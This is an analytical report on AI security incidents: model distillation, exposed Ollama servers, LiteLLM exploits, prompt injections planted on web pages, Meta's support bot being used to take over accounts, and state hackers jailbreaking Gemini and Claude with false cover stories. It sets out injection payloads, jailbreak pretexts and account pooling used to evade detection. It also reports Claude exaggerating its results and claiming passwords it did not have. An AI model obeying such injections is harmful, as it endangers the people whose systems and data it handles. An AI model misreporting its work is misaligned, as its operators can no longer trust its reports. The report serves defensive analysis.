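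American law doesn't settle whether this kind of copying is illegal. A Just Security article that calls for sanctions against the companies acknowledges that it is a novel question whether systematically extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets. The article considers a charge of unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act more promising, because the companies allegedly used fraudulent credentials to get past restrictions. But prosecutors could seldom enforce an indictment against people in China. Current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale (Osmonbekov, 2026). In 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked Congress for a new law against intentional distillation that violates terms of service, which suggests that existing law doesn't clearly cover it.

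American developers also face a charge of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on text collected from the web, often without permission, and copyright holders are suing them for it. Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's February post by calling the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI has noted that Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI used OpenAI's output to train its own models.

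Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of false accounts to get past deliberate barriers, and that copyright holders can sue American developers in American courts. It adds that the government has a security interest in the matter regardless of the developers' own record. These points support the charge of fraud but do little to settle the charge of theft. If training on someone else's words without permission is theft, American developers are open to the same charge. If it isn't, the case against the six companies rests on how they got access, and using false accounts at this scale is serious enough without calling it theft.

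### How much of a rival's performance distillation explains

US officials present distillation as the main reason why Chinese models are close behind American ones. The best-known evidence against this view is DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3, which the agencies call misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report had presented the figure as the cost of the final training run alone, excluding earlier research and data. The agencies are right that it understates the model's full cost, but they don't offer a better figure.

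If an exchange yields 1,000 tokens, an assumed but reasonable figure, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 13 billion tokens and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges produced 150 million. Base models are trained on trillions of tokens, so Claude's answers can't have supplied more than a tiny fraction of the text these models learned from. But developers use far less data for fine-tuning, where billions of tokens of carefully chosen answers could greatly improve coding or reasoning. DeepSeek's total still looks small for a company whose progress supposedly depended on copying, though it covers only Claude, and the agencies allege that DeepSeek also drew on GPT, Gemini and Grok.

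The effort the companies put into distillation is better evidence of how much they expected to gain than of how much they did gain. MiniMax redirected its traffic within a day, and Alibaba's operators, if Anthropic is right, ran 25,000 accounts for six weeks. Just Security, which has good reason to rate the gain highly, accepts that it is difficult to measure from outside and probably varies with the ability sought and the developer's skill in using the data.

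There is also a dispute about whether a company that copies models can ever take the lead. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on the day of the advisory that Chinese companies distil American models and "can never get ahead of us". Kratsios had argued in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time as American developers get better at detecting and limiting distillation. Bessent has a point about a student model that only imitates answers, because the loss rewards it for matching the teacher and not for doing better. His point is weaker when the teacher grades the student's own attempts, because a grader can recognise a solution it would not have found, so the student can in principle surpass the teacher.

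Distillation is one of several possible explanations for the progress of Chinese laboratories. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to an article in Just Security, which lists smuggled chips, computing power rented in other countries and training clusters in Southeast Asia among the ways the laboratories have kept up. Anthropic argues that its rivals' advances depend "in significant part" on extracted abilities, but it also notes that extraction at scale requires advanced chips. Good engineering matters too, since a developer who used the same answers with a worse training method would get a worse model.

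A controlled test would train the same student model twice, once with the teacher model's answers and once without, and compare the results. The six companies could run this test, but their American rivals have only the questions they received and the answers their models gave.

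## Attacks recorded on unsecured model servers and AI agents

Companies that sell access to a model can search their logs for suspicious questions, but people who run a model on their own server often have no logs, because Ollama, one of the most popular programs for this, doesn't record requests by default. Most public evidence about attacks on such servers therefore comes from honeypots, decoy systems that security companies set up to record attacks.

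Reports of attacks on AI systems often treat four different activities as one. Suppose the engineering firm installs Ollama for its staff on a rented server and leaves the server open to the internet.

- Scanning: a stranger's program finds the server, checks that it answers and asks which models it has. The firm has lost nothing yet.
- Unpaid use: someone sends the server their own work, and the firm pays for the computing time. Security companies call this LLMjacking, and they also use the term for running up another firm's bill with a stolen or guessed key.
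- Break-in: an attacker uses a flaw in the software to run programs on the machine itself. The model may play no part in it.
- Injection: an attacker uses direct or indirect prompt injection to control what the model does.

Of these attacks, only prompt injection requires a model to follow the attacker's instructions. A honeypot can record tens of thousands of scans without any attempt to manipulate a model, so the large numbers in these reports are weak evidence of how common prompt injection is.

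### How many servers are open

A scanner can find open Ollama servers by trying port 11434, Ollama's default, on one internet address after another. Users have been asking Ollama's developers for a built-in login since October 2023, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026). In September 2024 the founder turned down working code for one and advised owners to put a separate program in front of Ollama to check passwords. He later explained that owners need different arrangements and that Ollama should concentrate on serving models. LeakIX, which runs a search engine for exposed systems, calls this negligence and compares Ollama with MongoDB, a database program that once accepted connections from anywhere without a password. Attackers wiped over 27,000 MongoDB databases in January 2017, and MongoDB's developers eventually changed the defaults. A separate password check does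 work, but thousands of Ollama owners haven't installed one.

Estimates of the number of exposed Ollama servers differ by a factor of about 14. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. LeakIX counted 12,269 in February 2026, with the most in the United States (1,829), China (1,712) and France (1,425).

LeakIX used a stricter test, counting only servers with no authentication, but most of the gap between the two counts probably comes from the different lengths of time they cover. SentinelLABS counted every host that appeared at least once in 293 days of scanning, and 36% of them appeared exactly once. LeakIX reported what its scanner was finding at the time. SentinelLABS made 7.23 million observations, or about 24,700 a day. If each reachable host produced roughly one observation a day, about 25,000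 were open at any one time, only twice LeakIX's count. This fits SentinelLABS's finding that a core of about 23,000 hosts produced most of the observations. Many of the others were on home internet connections, where addresses change, so the same computer may have been counted more than once.

Cisco found far fewer servers, just over 1,100, by searching Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Only about a fifth of them were actively hosting models that a stranger could use. The figure of 175,000 is a sound count of hosts seen over most of a year, but an attacker could probably use only somewhere in the low tens of thousands on a given day.

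LeakIX estimates that about 1,000 of the 12,269 open servers it counted run old versions with a flaw from 2024 that lets an outsider take full control of the machine. An outsider can also make an open server upload its models elsewhere. If the engineering firm had fine-tuned a model on its letters, an outsider could take the model this way and search it for memorised passages, with no limit on the number of queries.

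SentinelLABS reports that 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, which it considers the most severe risk. This may overstate the danger, because the label shows only that a model can produce tool calls. The program that sent the request normally carries them out, and when a stranger queries the server, that program is the stranger's own. The risk is real where the owner has connected the model to files or other systems on the same machine, but an outside scan can't easily establish how many owners have done this.

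### Scanners at the door

GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on its decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 (88%) of these sessions in eleven days from 28 December. The requests named more than 70 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which Ollama users can't download and run. The senders were evidently looking for misconfigured gateways that would forward their requests to someone else's paid account.

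Their prompts were harmless. The most common was "hi", and others asked how many states the United States has or how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The answers help identify which model is responding, and such prompts are unlikely to set off an alarm. None of the prompts GreyNoise lists is an attempt to override an instruction.

GreyNoise attributed this campaign to a "professional threat actor" that was building a list of targets. Both addresses had a long record of trying to exploit other software, and together they had targeted more than 200 vulnerabilities. That is good evidence that the sender scans professionally, but it doesn't show who the sender works for, and GreyNoise didn't name a government.

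A smaller campaign in the same data used server-side request forgery, which means getting a server to make a web request on an outsider's behalf. Ollama can download a model from an address supplied by the requester, so an attacker can supply the address of a machine they control. If the server contacts that machine, the attacker knows that it accepts such requests from outsiders. The danger is greater when the server is inside a company's network, because the attacker may then be able to direct it to internal machines that outsiders can't reach. This method uses Ollama's ordinary download function and doesn't involve fooling a model, which the attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT had to do before any request went out.

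The senders used a public testing service that gives every probe its own web name, so a request to that name shows which server responded. The attacks came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% had the same technical fingerprint, which points to one shared tool. GreyNoise thought the senders were probably security researchers or people seeking rewards for reporting bugs, though a burst of 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas suggested that they were stretching the rules. GreyNoise didn't connect this campaign with a state either.

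Zenity Labs ran decoys of Ollama, LiteLLM, LangServe and OpenClaw from 22 February to 3 June 2026, and saw much the same behaviour from more than 1,400 addresses. About 60,000 requests only checked whether a server was running or which version it used. About 31,000 more were for the list of models, and 446 were prompts for a model to identify itself. One address sent the same greeting 2,619 times to each of eight models. Another sent about 23,000 greetings to a LiteLLM decoy while trying 40 different keys, including the default one. These two addresses made about 44,000 requests, so the totals reflect a few persistent programs more than a large number of attackers.

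Some probes went further and made crude attempts at direct prompt injection. Zenity Labs lists requests for the system prompt and an order to ignore all instructions, but doesn't say how many there were. It concluded that the traffic as a whole pointed to a malicious campaign, partly because other security services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. However, such services can also flag a harmless researcher's scanner just for scanning. Zenity Labs doesn't attribute any of the traffic to a state.

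Honeypots are also a poor way to look for state-sponsored groups, because they attract whoever scans the whole internet. A group that wanted the engineering firm's drawings would go to the firm's own server and might never connect to a decoy.

### Using other people's servers

There is less evidence about what happens after a scan. TechRadar's *Over 175,000 publicly exposed Ollama AI servers discovered worldwide* reports that attackers are already using open servers to generate spam and malicious content. *Proof Over Prediction* (Zenity, 2026) reports that Zenity's sensors recorded attackers using exposed AI endpoints in attacks on third parties. Neither source attributes this activity to a state.

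A state-sponsored group would have good reason to use unsecured model servers. Google and Anthropic can read their customers' questions and close accounts, but an unsecured server in somebody's home has no such supervision. SentinelLABS points out that websites tend to trust home connections, so an attacker who routes traffic through one looks like an ordinary household. The study doesn't identify a state-sponsored group that has done this. If one had, the server's owner would probably have no record of the questions.

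Models on open servers are usually much weaker than the leading commercial ones because they have to run on modest hardware. The most common size in the SentinelLABS data was 8 to 14 billion parameters. Models of that size can write spam in quantity, but an attacker who wants help with a difficult intrusion would get more from a stolen key to a commercial model.

### Breaking in for keys and computing power

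Gateways such as LiteLLM hold those keys. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that decoys of LiteLLM, Flowise, LangChain, Ollama and other AI programs drew attacks much more serious than scans.

One flaw was in LiteLLM's MCP gateway. When a visitor's access token failed the check, the software treated the visitor as a user without restrictions instead of refusing the request, so a token of a single letter was enough. Attackers also abused a feature for testing a new tool connection before saving it. The test ran whatever command the settings contained, and attackers sent settings that downloaded a cryptocurrency miner. Their code then returned a valid reply, so the test appeared to succeed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added this flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in June 2026, and researchers outside Wiz have linked its use to Qilin, a ransomware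 group.

Other attackers knew LiteLLM well enough to search the running program's memory for its master key, which a tool that only searches files would miss. They also prompted the model behind the gateway for its name. Wiz suggests this helped them decide whether to steal the key, use up the owner's quota or move on. On another decoy, an attacker hid a mining program in a folder with the same name as Claude Code's settings folder, where an administrator would be less likely to question it.

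Wiz doesn't attribute these intrusions to any state, and nothing in its account points to one. The mining programs suggest that many of the attackers wanted money, but that is only weak evidence against a state connection.

In March 2026, TeamPCP, the criminal gang that Google tracks as UNC6780, placed malicious code in LiteLLM itself, which let it reach LiteLLM's users without having to find an open server. The developers' *Security Update* (2026) traces the probable route to Trivy, a security scanner that ran automatically when they built new versions. Two tampered versions appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download packages. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes.

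*Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the code collected login keys, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and the settings files in which programmers often keep their API keys. It also installed a backdoor that fetched more programs from the attackers' server. LiteLLM had more than 95 million downloads a month, or about 88,000 every 40 minutes on average. The number of victims was probably much smaller, because automated systems repeat downloads and many request a fixed older version. LiteLLM reports that customers who ran its official packaged version weren't affected, because that package fixes the versions of its components in advance.

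The engineering firm could have lost its keys this way even if every port was closed and no model received a malicious prompt. Whoever held the keys could have used the firm's paid accounts from anywhere. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) called the operation sophisticated and attributed it to TeamPCP, as Paganini did, but neither source tied it to a state.

### Blind prompt injection

Wiz also reports what it calls blind prompt injection attacks on agents running on LangChain, Flowise, OpenWebUI and Node-RED. Security testers call an attack blind when the attacker can't see its result directly, and the reply from somebody else's agent may not show what the agent did.

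According to Wiz, the attackers' prompt told the agent to run a command that looked up a domain name they controlled, which contained a code for the target. If the lookup arrived, the attackers knew that the agent had a tool for running commands and had obeyed the prompt. They could then have the machine fetch more commands from a public text-sharing site. Successful sessions ended with a cryptocurrency miner on the machine.

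Wiz inferred prompt injection from the commands that ran on its decoys, using published examples as a guide. It didn't capture the prompts, which would have made this the strongest honeypot evidence that attackers manipulate agents in practice. A conventional flaw that lets an outsider run commands could leave very similar traces, and attackers were exploiting such a flaw in LiteLLM over the same period. The inference is plausible, but it needs a captured prompt to confirm it. This part of the account doesn't mention a state actor either.

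### Instructions planted in web pages

Researchers can find injections on public web pages by searching for the text, without a honeypot. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that publishes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. Its analysts first looked for typical phrases, such as those telling an AI to ignore its instructions. They then used Gemini to assess whether each suspicious passage belonged to the page's normal content, and people checked the results. The phrase search alone could not have given a reliable count of attacks, because most of the matches came from papers and articles about prompt injection.

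Some of the remaining passages were pranks that told AI assistants to change their tone. Others came from site owners who wanted summaries to include helpful context, or from businesses that wanted assistants to recommend them over competitors. Some were meant to keep AI agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finished loading. A small number were meant to steal data, and several told an agent to delete the files on its user's machine.

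Google doesn't publish the number of pages in each category, so readers can't calculate what share were pranks or malicious attempts. It reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but without a starting figure, that could mean a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The analysts found that even the destructive examples came mostly from individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking. They saw few advanced attacks, such as copies of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025, and they didn't link any of the pages to a government.

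The archive leaves out private email and most social media, so an attack like ShadowLeak, which arrived in one person's mailbox, would not appear in it.

In Unit 42's data, published on 3 March 2026 according to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, 28.6% of injections were meant only to make a model produce something irrelevant. Another 14.2% were meant to destroy data, and 9.5% to get past content moderation. Unit 42 also graded severity by what the injections were meant to do, so a hidden line telling an AI to delete its database counts as critical, while a request to print "cabbage" five million times counts as low. Both are lines of text on websites, and there is no sign that either worked.

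The case with the most obvious criminal motive, which Unit 42 reported in December 2025, was a page selling fake "military glasses". The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI advertisement checker approve it, which suggests real effort. Unit 42 calls the case the first real-world bypass of AI advertisement review in its headline, but also writes that it knows of no confirmed success against a checker in use.

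Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten more finds by the security company Forcepoint, whose list of posts dates the article to 22 April 2026. One find is a page that tells an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. The same page is among Unit 42's twelve cases, so the two collections aren't fully separate evidence. Sewani considers it ready to use in an attack because it specifies the amount, the link and the steps.

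Other entries look much less threatening. One page contains a request for a poem about corn, and a consultant's site has instructions for AI assistants to credit him by name and keep mentioning cows. A third includes a request for a secret key but also an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest. Sewani infers from wording shared between sites that organised groups are using common tools, but people may also have copied the phrases from the many public articles that explain them.

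Neither company documents a victim or attributes any of these pages to a state. Together with Google's sweep, their findings show that people are putting instructions for AI agents on ordinary websites and that some hope to make money from it, but they don't show that anyone has yet.

### Was the Meta takeover prompt injection?

Over the last weekend of May 2026, attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts. According to 404 Media, Meta had announced in March that it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts and that the assistant would be able to reset passwords. The accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force briefly displayed pro-Iranian images and messages, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

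An attacker would ask Meta's AI support chatbot to add a new email address to someone else's account, and could then use that address to reset the password. Meta confirmed that hackers had exploited the flaw, according to a Guardian report relayed by NDTV (2026). Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers to take* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, who wrote on 1 June that the company had resolved the issue and was securing the affected accounts, though it was unclear how many there were. The attackers did not take over accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Telegram users had reportedly been discussing the flaw since March.

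Willison (2026) thought this hardly qualified as prompt injection. The message he quotes is an ordinary, polite request in which the sender gives the target's username and the new address and offers to send a code. The sender doesn't claim any authority or tell the assistant to ignore anything.

Whether this was prompt injection depends on what Meta had told its assistant to do. If the system prompt required it to check that the person owned the account, and the request got it to skip the check, then the user overrode the operator's instructions, which is direct prompt injection. If there was no such requirement, the assistant did its normal job, but for someone who didn't own the account. Meta hasn't explained which it was. The second seems more likely, because such a plain request worked. An ordinary web form without the check would have failed in the same way. The assistant does fit David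 C's description of a confused deputy, since it had the power to change any account and used it for whoever asked.

This incident has the most visible political content of those recorded on exposed systems, but the available evidence doesn't establish who took over the accounts. Krebs on Security reports that pro-Iran hackers released a video of the method on Telegram, though the published reports don't show that Iran's government employed, funded or directed them. Instructions were also circulating on several Telegram channels, so the people who defaced the accounts may not have been the ones who made the video.

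## What state-sponsored hacking groups have been shown to do

Nobody has published enough evidence to say who defaced those Instagram accounts. Hacking groups that use commercial models as customers are easier to identify, because the company hosting a model can read the questions and may recognise who is asking. News coverage often runs together four claims about state-sponsored groups:

- They use commercial models as tools.
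- They tell the models false stories to get past refusals.
- They hide and multiply their access with pools of accounts.
- They inject instructions into other people's deployed models to steal data.

There is strong evidence that state-sponsored groups use models as tools, and weaker evidence for each later claim in the list. Only the claim about prompt injection concerns attacks on the model itself, and it is the one that should worry a firm whose assistant reads its email.

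### Commercial models as tools

In reports published in February and May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group named groups and described what they wanted from Gemini. The table keeps Google's wording for each group's tie to a government (PRC is the People's Republic of China, DPRK is North Korea). The new names come from the list Google published when it changed its naming system.

| Group | Google's wording for the tie | What it wanted from Gemini |
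|---|---|---|
| APT31 (TIDE CASTLE) | PRC-based | Analysis of security test results and testing plans for specific US targets |
| APT42 (CALANQUE ION) | Iranian government-backed | Official email addresses, research on business partners, personas, translation, debugging of malware |
| APT45 (GRASS NEPTUNE) | Associated with the DPRK | Analysis of known vulnerabilities and checks on attack code |
| UNC2970 | North Korean government-backed | Profiles of defence and security companies, with job roles and salaries |
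| APT27 (SHORE CASTLE) | PRC-nexus | Help writing a program to manage a network of relays |
| UNC795 | PRC-based | Research and help with faulty code, several days a week |

UNC2970 poses as corporate recruiters and asked Gemini about job titles and salaries, as a real recruiter might. An engineer is more likely to answer a message about a job if the title exists at the supposed employer and the salary is realistic. APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or situation that would get the target to respond.

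According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, APT45 worked on a larger scale, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and test published attack code. Google thinks the resulting collection of attacks would be impractical to manage without AI. The May report also describes hackers who gave a model more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases from a Chinese bug-reporting site so that it would analyse code more like an experienced specialist.

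Google inferred the purpose of APT27's program from its settings. The program allowed up to three relays in a row, whereas an ordinary VPN typically uses one, and it could manage routers and mobile Wi-Fi devices. A network like that can route an intrusion through household internet connections to disguise its origin. Google calls this purpose "likely", which seems about right given the evidence.

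Only Google can read Gemini's logs, but some evidence comes from malware, which anyone with a copy can examine. Google links Russia to intrusions against Ukrainian organisations in which analysts found two malicious programs padded with harmless code. One, LONGSTREAM, checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places for no useful reason. The other, CANFAIL, contained comments explaining that certain blocks of code did nothing. A human programmer hiding an attack would be unlikely to leave such comments, but a language model asked to write filler might.

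Questions put to a model are harder to link to later attacks. In February Google described a China-based group, Temp.HEX, that used Gemini and other AI tools to collect information on people in Pakistan. The group later included similar targets in its campaign, but Google did not see it attack anyone as a direct result of the research. The closest match is UNC6418, which searched for particular account credentials and email addresses and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts. Its campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector, which might reflect a government's interests, but Google lists the group as unattributed.

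The September edition added more groups and more automation. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* reports that BASIN CASTLE, which has ties to China, used models to profile important targets, write disguised malware and solve problems after breaking in. RAVINE CASTLE, also tied to China, asked Gemini how to anonymise leaked data before passing it to journalists and influencers. Mitchell adds that UNC5792, a Russia-based group, experimented with models in bots that monitor Telegram channels for information of interest to the Russian authorities.

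A few groups now let a model choose the next step in an attack. Google's May report describes a suspected China-linked attacker that used two agent programs, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike kept a record of what it had learned about the targets and used it to switch between scanning tools. Strix looked for vulnerabilities and checked whether they were real. Google writes that the combination suggests a move towards attacks with little human oversight, but does not report that either target lost data. By September, Google had still not seen an agent find and exploit an unknown vulnerability in a live target entirely on its own, according to Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*.

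All this is strong evidence that state-sponsored groups use commercial models, but much weaker evidence of how much the models help them. Google's February report calls language models "essential tools" for government-backed hackers, but it also finds no breakthrough that fundamentally changes the threat. The second statement is better supported, since these groups could already do most of the tasks in the table, only more slowly. Google also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security services. The trade press articles on its September edition repeat its findings without checking them independently, so three articles about one group still count as one source.

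### False stories that get past refusals

Models refuse some requests from hackers, and two groups tied to China tried to persuade Gemini to help by lying about who they were. APT31 claimed to be a security researcher testing Hexstrike. It then asked Gemini to analyse ways to run code on a target's machines, get past a web firewall and attack a database, using test results from specific organisations in the United States. UNC2814 posed as a router auditor. Its interests included the firmware of TP-Link devices and programs that use a protocol for exchanging business files.

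These stories are hard to counter because real security researchers ask the same questions. A tester hired by the engineering firm might paste in the same scan results and ask what to try next. Gemini cannot check whether the firm has agreed to the test, so it has to judge from the wording, which the attacker controls.

Google has shown that the groups told these stories, but the published samples include only the prompts, not Gemini's replies. In February Google wrote that APT31's approach automated its intelligence gathering, which implies that Gemini gave some useful answers. It also wrote that the groups in that part of the report triggered Gemini's safety responses. Gemini did not comply when UNC795 tried to create capabilities that Google's rules forbid. An attacker may complete most of a task before a refusal, or none of it, and an outsider cannot tell which happened to APT31.

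In November 2025, Anthropic attributed a hacking campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The operators told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company, and they divided the intrusions into small tasks that each looked harmless. The deception worked, and Claude Code did most of the hands-on work in attacks on technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a few of the attempted intrusions succeeded.

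Outside researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical traces, such as internet addresses or samples of the tools, that other defenders could use to find the same attackers or test the attribution. This objection is fair, especially for the claim that the Chinese state was behind the campaign, for which readers have only Anthropic's word. Anthropic's account of Claude's behaviour is easier to believe, partly because it includes unflattering details. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

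Under the usual distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection, all three groups were jailbreaking. The GTG-1002 case shows that this kind of attack can do real damage. The group did not need to attack anyone else's assistant, so a company that banned AI from its offices could still be one of the targets.

### Hidden and pooled access

Google and Anthropic close the accounts of hacking groups they recognise, so these groups have a reason to keep many accounts. Google's May report ties two China-linked clusters to tools for maintaining them.

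Google reports that UNC6201 tried to use a public script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Google doesn't say how many accounts, if any, the group obtained.

UNC5673 has mainly attacked governments in South and Southeast Asia, and its activity overlaps notably with Temp.HEX's. It uses a relay program that combines accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models, and a proxy server that lets software send compatible requests to different models. The group can share the cost of the accounts and switch between them.

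Pooling accounts also spreads the evidence across accounts and companies. In a hypothetical case, a group sends 3,000 prompts a day through 60 accounts, 20 with each of three companies. Each company sees 1,000 prompts, and each account sends only 50, about as many as a busy programmer. Someone who read all 3,000 prompts in order might find them suspicious, but only the group can see them all.

The evidence for pooling is limited because both groups used programs that anyone can download, and many people run a relay just to share the cost of a subscription. A copy of the program is little proof without the rest of the group's activity. The groups' tie to the Chinese government is also less clearly established than APT31's. Google still tracks both under UNC numbers and describes the tie as a "nexus", which could mean that a ministry employs the hackers, pays them or merely leaves them alone.

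Hackers can hide more effectively by avoiding the model companies. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that suspected members of UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, installed a downloadable model inside cloud systems they had already broken into. The victims paid for the computing time. No model company could read the prompts, so only the victims' own cloud monitoring could have caught the activity. Google has not confirmed its suspicion that UNC6508 was responsible.

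### Injection into other people's models

Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in its February report that it had not observed "direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products" by APT groups. This is the most relevant evidence on whether state-sponsored groups inject instructions into deployed models. Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) repeats the statement almost word for word. The mention of products matters because EchoLeak and ShadowLeak extracted data from products that connect a model to a user's mailbox, and the models' developers might have had no attack on the model itself to report.

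There is some doubt about which attacks the word "direct" covers. Read strictly, it could exclude an attacker who emails a Gemini user and lets the assistant find the message. It cannot cover jailbreaks, because the same report describes APT31's false story, and Google would have contradicted itself if it counted such stories as direct attacks. This supports keeping APT31 and UNC2814 off any list of state groups that have attacked a deployed model, regardless of the term used for their method in the May report's caption.

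In May Google found attackers targeting the software around the models, but it did not tie the OpenClaw add-ons or the tampering with LiteLLM to any state-sponsored group. Google also warns that an attacker who gets into a company's AI systems could use its models to find and remove sensitive information. This would not require an injection, because someone who had stolen an employee's login at the engineering firm could just ask the assistant for the salary letters, and the assistant would treat the thief as its user.

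Two later cases come closer to an attack on AI systems by a state-linked group. In one, according to Ticong, UNC6508 has targeted proprietary AI research, but it gets into networks by conventional means. In the other, suspected North Korean hackers tampered with Claude Code's settings file, which did not depend on a model following the attackers' instructions.

SecurityWeek's article on the September edition opens by describing a war that began with "relatively simple adversarial prompt injection into enterprise AI systems". It then lists state-sponsored groups that used models for research, phishing, malware and propaganda, but gives no example of such a group injecting anything into a company's AI system.

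The attackers who did plant instructions for other people's models were criminals. Google found that one gang, UNC6780, hid files in the folders that programming assistants read, containing instructions meant to make the assistants run the gang's commands. The gang also put hostile text in the comments of its own malicious code, apparently to make AI security scanners fail or skip the file. This is better evidence of real injection attempts than Wiz's inference from its decoys, because analysts have the text itself.

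Google's February statement also cannot show what state-sponsored groups did in late 2026, because the fuller version in the body of the report covers only 2025. Since then, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) has described a shift to autonomous attacks, and the November report from Google Threat Intelligence Group is titled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

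### How much silence proves

A sceptic can object that nobody should expect to hear about such an attack, because a public report requires someone to notice that data has gone, work out that an assistant sent it, find the text that instructed it to, connect that text to a known group, and decide to publish. Any of these steps can fail. If OpenAI holds the only record of a theft, it may not know which government's hackers rented the server that received the data, and Google can't examine that record.

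The published cases also over-represent careless groups. Google wrote in February that it disrupted campaigns on the basis of the attackers' "operational security failures". A group that avoids such failures is less likely to appear in the table above, and the best-funded services presumably make the fewest mistakes.

The force of the objection depends on how many attacks there have been. If each attack has a chance q of leading to a public report, and the attacks are independent, then the chance that n attacks produce no report at all is

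(1 − q)^n.

Nobody knows q, the chance that any one attack is reported. If it is 5%, the chance that none of ten attacks is reported is about 60%, and for a hundred attacks it is less than 1%. A lack of reports would then be good evidence that such attacks are not common, but poor evidence against occasional ones. If q is only 0.1%, the chance that none of a hundred attacks is reported is still about 90%, so a lack of reports would be very weak evidence.

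There is some reason to think q is not tiny for attacks on many people at once. Analysts caught UNC6780's injections because the gang put them in public code that anyone could read. They also caught North Korea's suspected attack on Claude Code users. An injection emailed to one official is probably harder to catch because few people will ever see it, and espionage groups often want access to just one mailbox.

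A common argument is that state-sponsored groups have little need for prompt injection while easier methods work. UNC6508 is an unusually clear example. According to Ticong, the group broke into systems that North American institutions use to manage medical and scientific research and installed malware that collected passwords and survived software updates. It used stolen credentials to take over an administrator's account, then set ordinary email rules that forwarded selected messages to its own account. Some of the intrusions went unnoticed for more than a year.

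Those forwarding rules did the same thing as ShadowLeak, but more effectively. ShadowLeak depended on what the user asked, and OpenAI could stop it for everyone with one fix. A forwarding rule works on every matching message, whether or not the victim uses an AI assistant, until somebody at that institution finds it. A group with UNC6508's skills would need a good reason to use prompt injection instead.

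State-sponsored groups do have reasons to use prompt injection instead of a forwarding rule. An attacker must break in to set up a forwarding rule but can send an injection by email, which may be easier against a well-defended ministry. An injection also leaves no malware behind and needs no stolen password. These groups already use difficult methods when an important target resists the easy ones, so the availability of easier methods explains why prompt injection might be rare among them but does not show that they never use it. The comparison will also change as companies let assistants read more and do more on their own.

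On present evidence, state-sponsored groups seem more likely to manipulate AI assistants rarely, if at all, than to do it often without being noticed. They have the skill, and researchers have published the methods. But the companies that caught these groups asking for job titles, debugging help and lists of email addresses have described plenty of other activity, and would probably have noticed this too if it were common. The groups' known thefts have also worked well without a manipulated assistant. This is a judgement about likelihood, and one well-documented case would disprove the stronger claim that no state-sponsored group has done it.

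### The Pravda network

A network of pro-Russian websites known as Pravda is a harder problem because it may influence chatbots without breaking into any system or giving them instructions. The sites publish large amounts of material that favours the Russian government, some of it false. A chatbot that searches the web may retrieve an article and repeat it to a user. The material may also end up in the training data of later models.

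Researchers disagree about how often this happens. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a substantial share of its tests. An academic study found much lower rates. The choice of questions can produce a large gap. A chatbot with web search will find little else when asked about an invented scandal that only the network has covered, whereas an ordinary question about the war in Ukraine also has thousands of reliable articles to draw on. A test built from known falsehoods shows what can go wrong, but it will overstate how often an ordinary user gets a false answer.

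Most of this material is misinformation rather than prompt injection, because the chatbot is still doing the user's task, but with a bad source. A false article that reaches a model through its training data is closer to data poisoning, which is tampering with the text a model learns from.

The argument for calling it injection is that the publisher writes text for a model to read on someone else's behalf, as Greshake and colleagues did with their web pages, and wants the answer to serve the publisher. But companies that write flattering articles about their own products do the same, as does anyone who hopes to appear in search results. If every attempt to influence an answer counted as prompt injection, the term would cover most of the persuasive writing on the web, and defenders could not use it to decide what to block.

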